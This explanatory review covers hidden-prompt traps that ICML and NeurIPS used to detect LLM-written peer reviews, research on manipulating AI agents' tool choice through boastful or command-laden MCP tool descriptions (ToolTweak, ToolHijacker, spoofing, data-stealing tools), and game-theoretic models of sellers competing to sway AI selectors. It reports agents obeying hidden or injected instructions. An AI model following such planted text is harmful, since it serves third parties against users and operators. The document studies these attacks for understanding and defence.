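ICML then used hidden prompts itself. Its 2026 reviewers worked under one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added text to the PDF that human readers couldn't see, instructing any language model to include both phrases in its review. The method comes from a paper by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah.

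The random choice protects honest reviewers. The number of possible pairs is

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion.

If a person writes a review that happens to contain ten phrases from the dictionary, those phrases form 45 pairs, and the chance that one of them is the pair chosen for that paper is about one in 320 million. ICML calculated a 0.0001 probability that it had wrongly flagged even one review by someone under the ban. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

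The ICML organisers detected language model use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They deleted these reviews. For 51 of the reviewers, more than half of their reviews were detected, so the organisers deleted all their reviews and removed these reviewers from the pool.

Some of the reviewers also had papers rejected. ICML requires authors to nominate a reciprocal reviewer for each submission, who reviews other people's papers in return. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they were responsible for, about 2% of all submissions. The first version of ICML's post linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and the organisers corrected this on 26 March.

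The trap worked because commercial models followed the hidden text. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models included the phrases more than 80% of the time. The 795 reviews show that this also happened in real use in early 2026, but the success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many reviewers uploaded a paper without being caught. ICML admits that the trap was easy to avoid and that people knew about it for almost the whole review period. It probably caught only reviewers who copied a model's output with little or no editing.

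A model that includes two odd phrases in its review may still refuse to give a bad paper a good score, because the phrases don't change the verdict and the model may treat the request for them as a rule about format. The 80% figure therefore doesn't conflict with GPT-5.4's resistance to demands for praise.

### Objections from reviewers

NeurIPS adopted the method for its 2026 conference, and some reviewers complained. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who argues that a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages the trust that peer review depends on. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the hidden prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the organisers' version of her own paper. She thinks the method may catch some problems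 but won't solve the larger ones, and that reviewers get too much blame.

The trap can also harm innocent authors. Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, and this revealed some of the hidden text in one paper. He assumed the authors had planted it and recommended rejecting the paper, then withdrew the accusation when he found hidden text in a second paper. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without realising it. The NeurIPS organisers say they tell anyone who reports a hidden prompt not to penalise the paper.

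A match may also be weaker evidence at NeurIPS than at ICML. The Transmitter's example phrases include "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. If NeurIPS used the same few phrases in many papers, ICML's error rate would not apply. The organisers won't discuss the details because that would make the trap less effective.

Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, replies that hidden prompts are practical and that researchers have given them "overwhelming support". He says people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated reviews without any effort. Agarwal and colleagues, including Shah, respond to the argument about trust by saying that they punished only people who had broken a promise, and they think peer review can't work if such promises mean nothing. Shah gives no figures for the support, and The Transmitter quotes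 only two critics by name, so it is hard to tell what most reviewers think.

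## Can a software tool's description make an AI agent pick it?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating other programs, which developers call tools. It can pick a tool and run it in one step, whereas an editor still has to approve a paper that gets a flattering AI review. One tool might look up the weather and another might search the web, and for common jobs many tools do much the same thing.

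### What the agent sees

For each tool, the model receives a name, a description and a list of parameters, which are the inputs the tool needs. Suppose a user asks whether it will rain in Paris. The model writes the name of a weather tool and the input "Paris", ordinary code runs the tool, and the model uses the result to write its answer. The model never sees the tool's code. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, point out that nothing in this arrangement ensures that a description matches what the tool does.

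Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Before that, developers had to define the connection to each tool by hand. Under MCP, a tool maker publishes a server, a program that offers one or more tools and lists their names and descriptions. A client inside the user's AI application fetches the list and passes it to the model. According to *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the client puts the list in the system prompt, which normally holds the operator's instructions.

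Commands are harder to recognise in a tool's description than in a CV, because a tool's description is supposed to tell the model when to call the tool, whereas a CV shouldn't tell the selector what to do. A request to call the tool as often as possible differs only slightly from a legitimate instruction about when to call it.

When there are too many tools to fit in the prompt, a retrieval step first narrows the list, as it does for products. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Software converts the user's request and every tool description into lists of numbers, then keeps the few descriptions whose numbers are most similar to the request's.

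Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 servers in the official MCP registry in mid-July 2026 and 24,135 less than six weeks later. Some tool makers charge for each call, and others earn money from advertisements or commission links in the results, so they can earn more when agents pick their tools.

How much it pays is less clear. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MPMA*, estimate that one popular web search server could earn $310,250 a year. They assume 170,000 installations, with 1% of users paying for ten calls a day at $5 per thousand calls. But those assumptions give

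170,000 × 0.01 × 10 × $0.005 × 365 = $31,025,

a tenth of their figure. The same error feeds into their estimate that a manipulative server could gain more than $200,000 a year in web search alone.

### Why a biased pick can do more harm here

An agent often calls only one tool, so the tool with the second-best description may not be used at all. The user may never learn that there was a choice, unlike a shopper, who can scroll past the first blender on a list.

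The agent also runs the tool it chooses. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *MalTool* that a tool on the user's own device inherits the agent's access to files, which can include private documents, passwords and the agent's memory of earlier tasks. The tool doesn't automatically receive the user's request, but the agent may pass it on as an input. A tool that runs on its maker's server gets only what the agent sends, but that may include an address or the text of a private email. About half of the servers in the official registry were of this kind in August 2026.

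The agent can't check what the tool did with this data. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) note in *Spoofing the Toolbox* that the agent sees only the message the tool returns, so a malicious copy of a weather tool can steal a password while reporting the weather correctly. Many applications show the user the tool's description and ask for permission first. That helps only if the description looks suspicious. Shi and colleagues also cite research showing that a server can change its description after the user has approved it.

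Most of the experiments below use harmless tools and test whether a description can get an agent to pick one tool over equally good competitors. An ordinary company might also want to do this.

### Two copies of the same tool

Faghih and colleagues published the simplest test in May 2025. They took 258 requests that each needed one tool, gave the model two copies of that tool and edited the description of one copy. They ran every request with the copies in both orders, because GPT-4.1 called the first of two unedited copies correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. *BiasBusters* (2025) also found that when several tools would do equally well, models either keep choosing one provider or favour tools listed earlier.

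The table shows how often each model correctly called the edited copy and the unedited one. A model could call both.

| Added to one description | GPT-4.1, edited | GPT-4.1, unedited | Qwen2.5-7B, edited | Qwen2.5-7B, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request to call the tool whenever possible | 71.5% | 23.6% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
| A claim to be the most effective tool | 79.5% | 18.0% | 58.1% | 18.2% |
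| Both, in one sentence | 78.3% | 10.5% | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| A claim that someone actively maintains the tool | 79.7% | 18.6% | 47.7% | 27.1% |
| A claim that OpenAI trusts the tool | 55.2% | 42.2% | 39.0% | 36.8% |
| All the effective edits together | 75.6% | 6.2% | 69.6% | 6.2% |

Faghih and colleagues report that the single sentence got a tool used more than seven times as often as its unedited rival, and the combined edits more than eleven times as often. These ratios overstate how much the edit increases a tool's own use, because the rival's use also falls. When neither copy was edited, GPT-4.1 called each about 47% of the time, averaged over both orders. Adding the single sentence to one copy raised its share to 78%, less than double, and lowered the rival's to 10.5%.

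The claim worked better than the request on both models, which fits Caville and colleagues' results with web pages. But the request also worked on its own, perhaps because a request looks less out of place in a tool description than on a web page. Changing the tone had very little effect.

The results also depended heavily on the model. With only the single sentence added, o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, correctly called the edited copy in 87.2% of cases and the unedited copy in none. When the researchers combined that sentence with all the other edits, the same model called the edited copy in 45.4% of cases and the unedited copy in 37.8%. Faghih and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify a model's preferences, but that wouldn't explain why adding more claims nearly cancelled the effect.

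### ToolTweak's loop

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, October 2025) tests a more realistic case than two identical tools, using real ones from RapidAPI, a marketplace for online services. It covers ten tasks, including weather forecasts, news, language detection, QR codes and checking email addresses. For each task, the researchers, from Oxford and Microsoft, chose five tools that could do the job and wrote 100 user requests. They also shuffled the order of the tools.

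The attacker is a tool maker who can change the tool's name and description but not its parameters. The marketplace tells the attacker how often agents call each tool, and provides the competitors' descriptions and a sample of user requests. The attacker wants the name and description that maximise

Σ P(the agent calls this tool | system prompt, all the tool definitions, request q),

summed over the requests q.

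A language model writes a new name and description for the promoted tool, following instructions to use subjective wording and implied comparisons while staying believable. The agent then handles the 100 requests, and the program records the share in which the agent calls that tool. The writing model receives this share, along with its earlier attempts and their results, and writes another version. After ten rounds, the attacker keeps the version with the highest share. Sneh and colleagues compare this to A/B testing, in which companies try several versions of a page and keep the one that performs best.

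They promoted each tool in turn, using the same model to write the description and to act as the agent. They also tested a fixed suffix made up of a few boasts from the combined edit of Faghih and colleagues. The table shows how often the agent picked the promoted tool, averaged over all tasks and tools.

| Agent | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
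| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

With five tools, each would be picked about 20% of the time on average without manipulation. ToolTweak quadrupled that on DeepSeek, but the suffix did better on the other five models, and by a wide margin on Grok 3 Mini. Anyone can copy the suffix, and it requires no search, usage statistics or knowledge of the competitors.

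The loop is still useful. The writing model had to keep its text believable, while the suffix is an undisguised boast, and ToolTweak's text keeps more of its effect if the operator first has a model paraphrase the descriptions. But the experiment suggests that such a boast was usually enough to sway an unprotected agent of that period.

ToolTweak's figures are also slightly inflated, because each is the best score from ten rounds, measured on the same requests that guided the search. Luck alone would put the best of ten scores a few points above the average. That is small next to DeepSeek's gain of 61 points, but it could account for a fair part of Llama's 14. In a harder test, where the attacker saw neither the requests nor the competing tools, the promoted tool still got about 60% of calls, compared with about 80% when the attacker had full knowledge.

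When Sneh and colleagues tested one model's tool descriptions on another, the results depended more on which model chose the tool than on which wrote the description. DeepSeek picked the promoted tool about 60% of the time regardless of the writer, while Gemini and Llama mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Two otherwise identical tools also got very different numbers of calls when their names differed only in ending with 1 or 2, possibly because the numbers look like a ranking. In a few runs, Gemini failed to get its tool picked more often and then gave it a competitor's name, which the system rejected as a duplicate.

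An attacker in this setting can't change a tool's parameter list. Some tools had such long and complicated lists that Gemini struggled to call them correctly, and a better description could do little to help.

### Commands and advertising copy

ToolHijacker, which Shi and colleagues published in April 2025, injects instructions into a tool's description and optimises their wording. The attacker can't query the agent or see the other tools, so they refine the description on an imitation of the system, with invented requests, invented tools, and their own search program and language model. One part of the description resembles likely requests, so that the search program shortlists the tool, and the other persuades the model to choose it.

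The test covered fourteen tasks, each phrased in 100 ways. GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool 96.43% of the time in a library of 199 honest tools and 85.14% of the time in a library of 9,650. Across eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, the success rate never fell below 70%. A version of the attack that used the weights of open models did no better on GPT-4o than one that tried different texts, so here too the weights weren't necessary.

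Shi and colleagues also measured retrieval separately. In one task, GPT-4o chose the tool 99% of the time when the tool had its complete description. With only the first half, the tool always reached the shortlist, but the model chose it 5% of the time. With only the second half, the tool reached the shortlist 65% of the time, and the model chose it in 63% of all cases, nearly every time it was shortlisted. Ordinary handwritten commands succeeded in at most 32% of cases in the smaller library, which Shi and colleagues attribute mainly to the search program not finding them.

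In May 2025, Wang and colleagues studied how MCP servers could be manipulated for profit rather than theft. In a popular MCP application, they had one manipulative server compete with five others that did the same job, and they repeated this for eight kinds of server and five models. When its description began with a short superlative, the manipulative server received 100% of calls in nearly every setting, compared with the 16.67% it would get if all six had equal chances.

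They then tried promotional rewriting, which looks less suspicious. GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions in four advertising styles, and an automated search toned down the most obvious exaggerations. The average success rates were 91.88% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 78.75% on DeepSeek-V3, 73.75% on Qwen3-235B, 62.81% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.19% on GPT-4o. On every model except GPT-4o, presenting the description as expert advice worked best and succeeded at least 95% of the time.

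The individual results vary widely. On GPT-4o, the exaggerated style won every call for the web search server, one in ten for the weather server, and none for the other six. Each kind of server was tested with only ten requests, and a model that favours one server tends to choose it all ten times. Wang and colleagues also calculated the 16.67% baseline instead of measuring it. If a model already favours one of six equivalent servers, as *BiasBusters* found, a server with an honest description could score 0% or 100% without any manipulation. The plain superlative's near-perfect record across 40 settings is too consistent to be explained this way, but GPT-4o's average of 22% may not reflect any effect.

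### Newer models

In October 2026, Dai and colleagues published a tool-spoofing attack in which a malicious tool takes the place of a particular honest one. The attack succeeded 83% of the time on average and 92% of the time on GPT-5. People found the malicious tool's description about as unsuspicious as an honest one.

For comparison, they ran the older attacks on models that had not been used in writing the texts. With ten tools to choose from, ToolHijacker's descriptions succeeded in 81% or 89% of cases on GPT-5, depending on the set of tools, and in 72% or 62% on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from 2026. The advertising-style descriptions succeeded less often, in 36% or 51% of cases on GPT-5 and 25% or 34% on Qwen3.8. These figures may understate how well the older attacks can work, because researchers presenting a new attack have little reason to tune the old ones for the best results.

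A model can also become much better at refusing harmful commands while remaining easy to influence in its choice of tools. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models with tools that really ran. In three of their tests, a malicious tool's description included a boast to attract the agent, and the tool attempted something harmful once the agent called it. Against GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 1.25% of cases when the tool returned a fake error message containing a command, and in none when it returned a message made to look as if it came from the user. The attack succeeded in 86.25% of cases when the tool asked for an input it didn't need, such as the name of the model.

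That last attack works only if the agent calls the malicious tool, so GPT-5 must have called it at least 86% of the time in that test. It probably did well in the other two tests because it ignored the commands after calling the tool. The study doesn't show how often GPT-5 would have called the tool without the boast, so the boast may not have caused some of these calls. The unnecessary input worked less often on Claude 4 Sonnet than on GPT-5 (25% of the time), but the fake error message worked more often (35%).

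### Do real tool makers do this?

There is little direct evidence of this happening outside experiments. The means are available, since anyone can publish an MCP server or a skill, which is a package of instructions that an agent can load. *MetaCascade* (2026) describes an attacker who downloads a skill from a public registry, changes its description and uploads it again, but this was also an experiment.

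*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), the best survey of commercial behaviour, is about advertisements. The researchers contacted public MCP servers in November 2026, and 101,363 responded and listed what they offered. Only 579 of these (0.57%) showed evidence of paid advertisements or commission links, as did 52 of 122,656 tool packages that users install themselves. When the researchers could tell who had inserted an advertisement, it was nearly always the server's operator. Only 9.3% of the advertisements were explicitly labelled as sponsored.

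A few tool makers already profit from calls to their tools in ways users may not notice. However, an advertisement in a tool's result appears after the agent has picked the tool. Pouryousef and colleagues classified self-promotion separately from advertising, so their counts don't measure how many descriptions contain boasts.

Real tools may also compete less directly than the ones in the experiments. Afsar randomly sampled 400 servers that users install on their own devices and could get only 195 to start. Among the 2,756 distinct tools these offered, no two by different makers had nearly identical names and descriptions. This suggests that the identical copies Faghih and colleagues tested are unusual, although Afsar's method compares wording and would miss two tools that do the same job but describe it differently. Under MCP, users normally decide which servers to install, so a manipulative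 description can take calls only from other servers the same user has chosen. Wang and colleagues assume that 80% of users install at least one competing server, but they give no data for this.

Another clue is that descriptions rarely change. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers in the official registry for 89 days and found that only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten. A tool maker running a loop like ToolTweak's would rewrite descriptions constantly, so few in that registry can be doing so. The most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of all recorded changes. Some of their makers could be testing different wordings, but routine updates would look the same. These figures also wouldn't reveal a tool maker who put a boast in the description on the first day and left it there.

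## What happens when every candidate manipulates?

A boast in one tool's description works partly because competing tools don't have one. Once the makers of those tools notice, they have a reason to boast too. In tests with product pages and CVs, the average gain shrank as more candidates edited their text. A simple model shows why candidates may keep editing anyway.

### Ten equal blenders

Suppose that a shopping assistant recommends one of ten blenders. Each blender has a score v, which covers everything that makes the assistant favour it, including the wording of its description. Under the formula that Allouah and colleagues fitted to shopping agents' purchases, blender i's chance of winning the recommendation is

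P(i) = exp(v_i) / [exp(v_1) + … + exp(v_10)].

If all ten scores are equal, each blender has a 10% chance.

Now suppose that an edited description adds 2 to a blender's score. That multiplies its weight in the formula by exp(2), or about 7.39. A company that edits alone has a chance of

7.39 / (7.39 + 9) ≈ 45%,

and each of its rivals drops to about 6%. If the other nine companies edit and one doesn't, that company's chance is

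1 / (1 + 9 × 7.39) ≈ 1.5%.

If all ten edit, the extra weight cancels out and everyone is back at 10%.

Editing also has a downside, such as an agency's fee or the risk of a penalty. Suppose this downside is as bad for each company as losing 5 percentage points. The table shows what one company ends up with after subtracting that loss.

| | No rival edits | All nine rivals edit |
|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't edit | 10 | 1.5 |
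| The company edits | 45 − 5 = 40 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

The company does better in both columns if it edits, and the same is true for any number of rivals editing in between. But when all ten companies edit, each ends up with 5 instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone has a reason to make a choice that leaves them all worse off.

How many companies edit depends on the cost of editing. The first company to edit gains 35 points, but the last gains only 8.5. At a cost of 12 points, six companies would edit and a seventh would have no reason to. If editing were free, all ten would edit and end up where they started, so there would be no dilemma, at least for the companies.

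The result also depends on some less obvious assumptions. Every company's edit has to be equally effective, and worth the same 2 units no matter how many others edit. The assistant always has to recommend exactly one blender, so that editing can't change the total. The companies have to choose only once, with no way to make a deal or retaliate.

### Can the companies keep a truce?

Real sellers compete for months or years. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models sellers who decide in every round whether to attack, after seeing what the other did in the previous round. They may hold back if they expect an attack to provoke lasting retaliation.

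In the blender example, suppose that the first edit makes everyone edit forever. A company that breaks the truce gets 40 once and 5 in every later round, instead of 10 each time. If it values each round at δ times the one before, the truce is worth keeping when

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 40 + 5δ / (1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.86. If a round lasts a week, most companies are far more patient than that. The harder part is noticing an edit and knowing that it was one. Hu assumes that sellers see each other's actions perfectly and points out that this is the best case for cooperation, since real sellers mostly see rankings, citations and traffic.

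Hu also finds that a partly effective defence can give sellers more reason to attack. In the model, when two attacks succeed at once, users lose trust and the whole market shrinks. If attacks always work, a war is very costly, which helps deter it. A defence that stops only some attacks makes a war less damaging, while a single attack can still be profitable. This result is theoretical, and the range in which it holds depends on the cost of attacking and how quickly the market shrinks.

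### How well the model fits real choices

Chu and Hou (2026) ran the closest test in *Incumbent Advantage*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings and ingredients. One came from a well-known brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine were invented. The models always chose the well-known brand. The researchers then added the same made-up claim about dermatologists and a clinical trial to one, three, six or all nine of the invented products.

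The last column shows what the choice model predicts for the well-known brand if the claim keeps the value it had when only one product made it.

| Products making the claim | Each one's share | Well-known brand's share | Predicted share of the brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% | – |
| 1 | 80.2% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 55.0% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 4.1% | 75.4% | 4.0% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 93.8% | 2.7% |

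The prediction was badly wrong. The claim lost nearly all its value as it spread, so the edits did more than cancel each other out, and the models went back to choosing the familiar name. Baxi and colleagues' sentence also seemed to lose its influence on DeepSeek once most CVs contained it. When nine products make the same claim in the same words, it doesn't distinguish them and may look suspicious. Real sellers would word their claims differently, which could preserve more of the effect.

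Chu and Hou describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma and stress that the invented brands that didn't make the claim received no recommendations in 1,414 trials. But those brands also had none before anyone edited, so they lost nothing by refusing to edit. When all nine made the claim, each got 0.7% of recommendations, slightly more than at the start. If editing took more effort than a gain of 0.7 points was worth, all nine would end up worse off, but then the ninth brand would have no reason to edit. The well-known brand, whose description stayed neutral throughout, was harmed most in this experiment.

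The choice model predicts outcomes better when the edits vary. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an AI search answer draws on one of five pages while up to four rival pages use a mix of rewriting methods. With GPT-OSS-120b writing the answers, an unedited page's share was 20% when nobody edited and 18% when averaged across the different numbers of rivals editing. Under the choice model, that loss implies rival edits worth about 0.26 units. This is consistent with two of the three rewriting methods, which were worth roughly 0.12 and 0.40 units when only one page was edited. These values are far below the 2 units in the blender example, so an abstainer loses a few percentage points rather than nearly all of its share.

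The assumption of a fixed total can fail too. When Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four products, each seller gained by adding an injection, whatever the others did. But as more sellers added them, all of them got fewer recommendations than when nobody did. Claude 3 Opus, the model behind Perplexity in this test, often refused to recommend anything when it encountered several injections. Sellers can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even if injections are free, because the assistant can decline to recommend any product.

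These contests were small and staged. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of GEO research, notes that the experiments by Nestaas and colleagues do not show what would happen on the open web. It recommends testing every method with different shares of the documents edited, from none to all.

### Twenty rounds of copying the winners

In the blender example, each company edits once. In practice, sellers can copy what won last time, and do so repeatedly. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 rounds of this in *CHASE* with documents from C-SEO Bench, using 20 queries in each of its six domains and five to ten documents per query.

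In each round, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents five times, with the documents shuffled each time, and the top 10% by average rank count as winners. A program measures 25 features of every document, such as its length and the number of headings and citations. A simple statistical model then picks the five features that best separate the winners from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini leaves the winners unchanged and rewrites about 29% of the losing documents to bring these features closer to the winners' average. It is instructed to preserve the facts and invent nothing.

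Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the documents from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Using a different company's model for each job reduces the risk that the judge gives its own writing higher scores.

The main measure is the rank correlation between a document's closeness to the winning style and its judged quality. It would be 1 if closer documents were always judged better, and 0 if there were no relation. The table gives averages over five runs.

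| Domain | Correlation, start | Correlation, round 20 | Quality, start | Quality, round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web questions | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debates | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average, so having the winning style became a weaker sign that a document was good. Average quality fell only slightly, from 2.82 to 2.79. Quality rose in retail, barely changed in news and debates, and fell most in books. The documents also didn't become much more alike, although the H in CHASE stands for homogenization.

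Gao and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, nobody rewrote anything, so the similarity between documents in retail and debates necessarily stayed the same. In the second, which is more informative, GPT-5.4-mini rewrote the documents as before, but towards randomly chosen features instead of the winners' features. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debates and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main experiment. This suggests that copying winners, rather than rewriting in general, caused most of the drop in correlation. The debate comparison is weak, though, because the control's correlation started at 0.009 and had little room to fall.

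The effect is also small and noisy. The correlations were weak to begin with, and more than three-quarters of the average decline came in the first five rounds. In news, the correlation was 0.191 at round 15, above where it had started, then ended at 0.060. Because the measure compares quality with style rather than with rank, it doesn't show that Gemini ranked worse documents higher. Claude seems to be a reasonable judge, since its scores had a correlation of 0.58 with those of three people who scored 60 of the documents.

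### When the platform fights back

The selector in CHASE never changes, but in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) simulated a contest in which a supplier and an AI search platform respond to each other over five rounds. The supplier sees the platform's latest defence and rewrites its shopping pages with AutoGEO, an automated method for getting pages cited more. The platform compares the pages before and after the rewrite, works out what the supplier is doing, and updates a warning in the model's prompt.

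The early edits were mild, but later rewrites became worse than the original pages and accumulated unsupported claims and invented details. In the first round, the platform's notes on the supplier's tactics described headings, bullet points and concise wording. By the third, they described pages made to look like authentic sources and to hide that anyone had optimised them.

The damage to users is less clear. Xu and colleagues report that the answers stayed worse than those from a system without manipulation, but the answers' scores hardly changed between the first and fifth rounds. Clarity went from 0.551 to 0.549, while depth and insight each rose by about 0.01. The paper illustrates the invented claims with one representative document, which doesn't show how common they were. The study also has only one supplier, which competes against the platform rather than other sellers.

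By contrast, an audit of 3,472 rewrites in CHASE found invented content in 3.4%. The defence may explain why Xu and colleagues' supplier invented more, but the two simulations also used different rewriting methods and instructions.

Xu and colleagues use a version of the choice formula to explain why the platform may give up on penalising manipulation. Each page's score rises with its quality and falls with a penalty for signs of manipulation. If good pages tend to show the same signs, such as clear headings and plenty of statistics, the penalty lowers their scores too. The more the signs of quality and manipulation overlap, the weaker the platform's best penalty becomes, until it is zero. The contest can then reach what they call an inert outcome, in which the supplier has nothing more to gain from improving its content, the platform barely penalises manipulation, and further moves make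 little difference. They propose rewarding verifiable content as a way out of this outcome.

### Does the contest ever settle?

In one eight-round contest run by Xu and colleagues, the supplier's visibility levelled off by the fifth round. Whether this happens in general depends on how sharply the selector favours the leader, according to Dekel, Madmon and colleagues in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026). They treat documents as points on a map, where distance represents difference in content. A publisher gains exposure by being close to the AI's answer and is penalised for moving away from its original document. One publisher at a time makes any change that benefits it, and the contest settles when no publisher can gain by moving alone.

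If the closest document gets all the exposure, a tiny edit can take that exposure from the leader. Somebody nearly always has a reason to make such an edit, so the contest almost never settles. Dekel and colleagues found that some of these contests have no stable outcome.

They also tested the formula from the blender example, which extends a 1989 economic model of rivals who spend resources to win a prize. In simulations with five publishers, every contest settled when the answer drew on all five documents. Fewer contests settled when the answer drew on only some of the documents, as in a search system that first makes a shortlist. Dekel and colleagues also proved that contests under this formula can go on forever if it is steep enough that a small lead wins almost everything. An agent that sends nearly every call to one of two identical tools is close to that case, so tool makers may have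 more reason than web publishers to keep editing.

Users aren't necessarily better off when the contest settles. In most of the simulations, giving everything to the closest document produced more relevant answers and sources, although publishers had to change their documents more. But publishers in this model can't lie, and moving a document closer to the answer makes it more relevant by definition, so the model leaves out the harm that Xu and colleagues saw.

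Sellers can also respond to each other by changing tactics. Sourirajan and colleagues trained a small model to read the competing pages and choose a combination from 15 editing styles to suit them. As the number of edited rivals rose from none to all four, pages edited by every method lost visibility. Pages that used a single style fell below the 20% visibility that an unedited page had at the start. Pages edited by the trained model lost the least, 11.4% of their original visibility, and stayed well above 20%.

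However, only one of the five pages used the adaptive editor. If all five used it, their shares would have to average 20% again, and each seller would need a new advantage. The page's score for faithfulness to the original also fell, from 8.29 without rewriting to 4.90 with the editor. Sourirajan and colleagues had told the rewriting model not to invent facts, and they point out that the score penalises true additions as well as false ones. The drop therefore doesn't show how much of the added material was false, and a selector can't determine that from reading the page either.

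### Who loses

Candidates who refuse to edit their descriptions are the most obvious losers. They lose more when their rivals' edits are stronger, and the loss ranges from a couple of points in the test by Sourirajan and colleagues to nearly everything in the blender example.

Among candidates that edit their descriptions, skill at writing can outweigh the quality of the product. Suppose that one of the ten blenders is better than the rest, and that this adds 1 to its score. If nobody edits, it has a 23% chance of being chosen. If all ten companies edit equally well, its chance is still 23%, and the only loss is what they spent on editing. But if the better blender's maker gains only 1 unit from editing while its rivals gain 2, its chance falls to 10%, the same as everyone else's. If its maker doesn't edit at all while its rivals gain 2, the chance is about 4%. A small company without a marketing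 budget, or an applicant writing in a second language, could be in this position.

None of these studies tests that case directly, with candidates of known quality and writers of different skill. Cheap writing assistants might narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled writers, since everyone can use one. But they might widen it if the strongest methods require many test queries or an agency with hundreds of accounts.

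Shoppers are harmed when the AI picks a worse blender or when they believe an invented claim. Evidence is mixed on whether they are worse off overall when every seller edits its description. Quality barely changed in CHASE, and some edits add information that shoppers want. Invented claims are the bigger danger, because a shopper who sees the same fake trial in nine descriptions learns nothing about which product is best and may wrongly believe that all nine went through a trial.

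For the selector's owner, the style of a description becomes a less reliable guide to quality. The owner may also pay more to run the model, since AutoGEO made pages 2.2 times as long on average in tests by Sourirajan and colleagues. If the model responds to conflicting injections by recommending nothing, a shop that uses it loses the sale. An owner that sells advertising may recover some of these losses, because sellers whose edits cancel out have more reason to pay for a place at the top. Chu and Hou note that OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers in February 2026.

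## Which edits count as manipulation, and who decides?

A shop that wants to stop sellers from gaming its assistant has to tell them which edits it forbids. A ban on every edit meant to influence the assistant's choice would also stop a seller from adding a product's missing wattage. If the shop banned only false statements, sellers could still hide commands to the assistant in their descriptions, because a command isn't a statement.

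### Five edits of one description

Suppose that a blender's listing talks mostly about its colours and the history of its maker. The company could make any of these edits:

1. It adds the motor's true power, 1,200 watts.
2. It moves the wattage to the first line.
3. It has a chatbot rewrite the listing in a style the assistant favours, without changing any facts.
4. It adds that this is the quietest blender on the market, although it has never measured another one.
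5. It hides a command in white text that tells the assistant to rank the blender first.

The table applies four tests to each edit.

| Edit | Is it true? | Can people see it? | Is it addressed to the machine? | Would the buyer want it to count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wattage added | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wattage moved to the top | Yes | Yes | Partly | The wattage, but not its position |
| Favoured style | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the listing becomes clearer |
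| Unsupported superlative | Nobody knows | Yes | No | Only with evidence |
| Hidden command | Doesn't apply | No | Yes | No |

The tests give the same result for the first edit and, where they apply, for the last, but different results for the three in between. The favoured style passes the truth test but fails the third test, because the company chose the style for the machine. The superlative passes the visibility test and isn't aimed at the machine, since advertisers have always made such claims to people. Every honest tool description would also fail the third test, because tool makers have to write them for a model.

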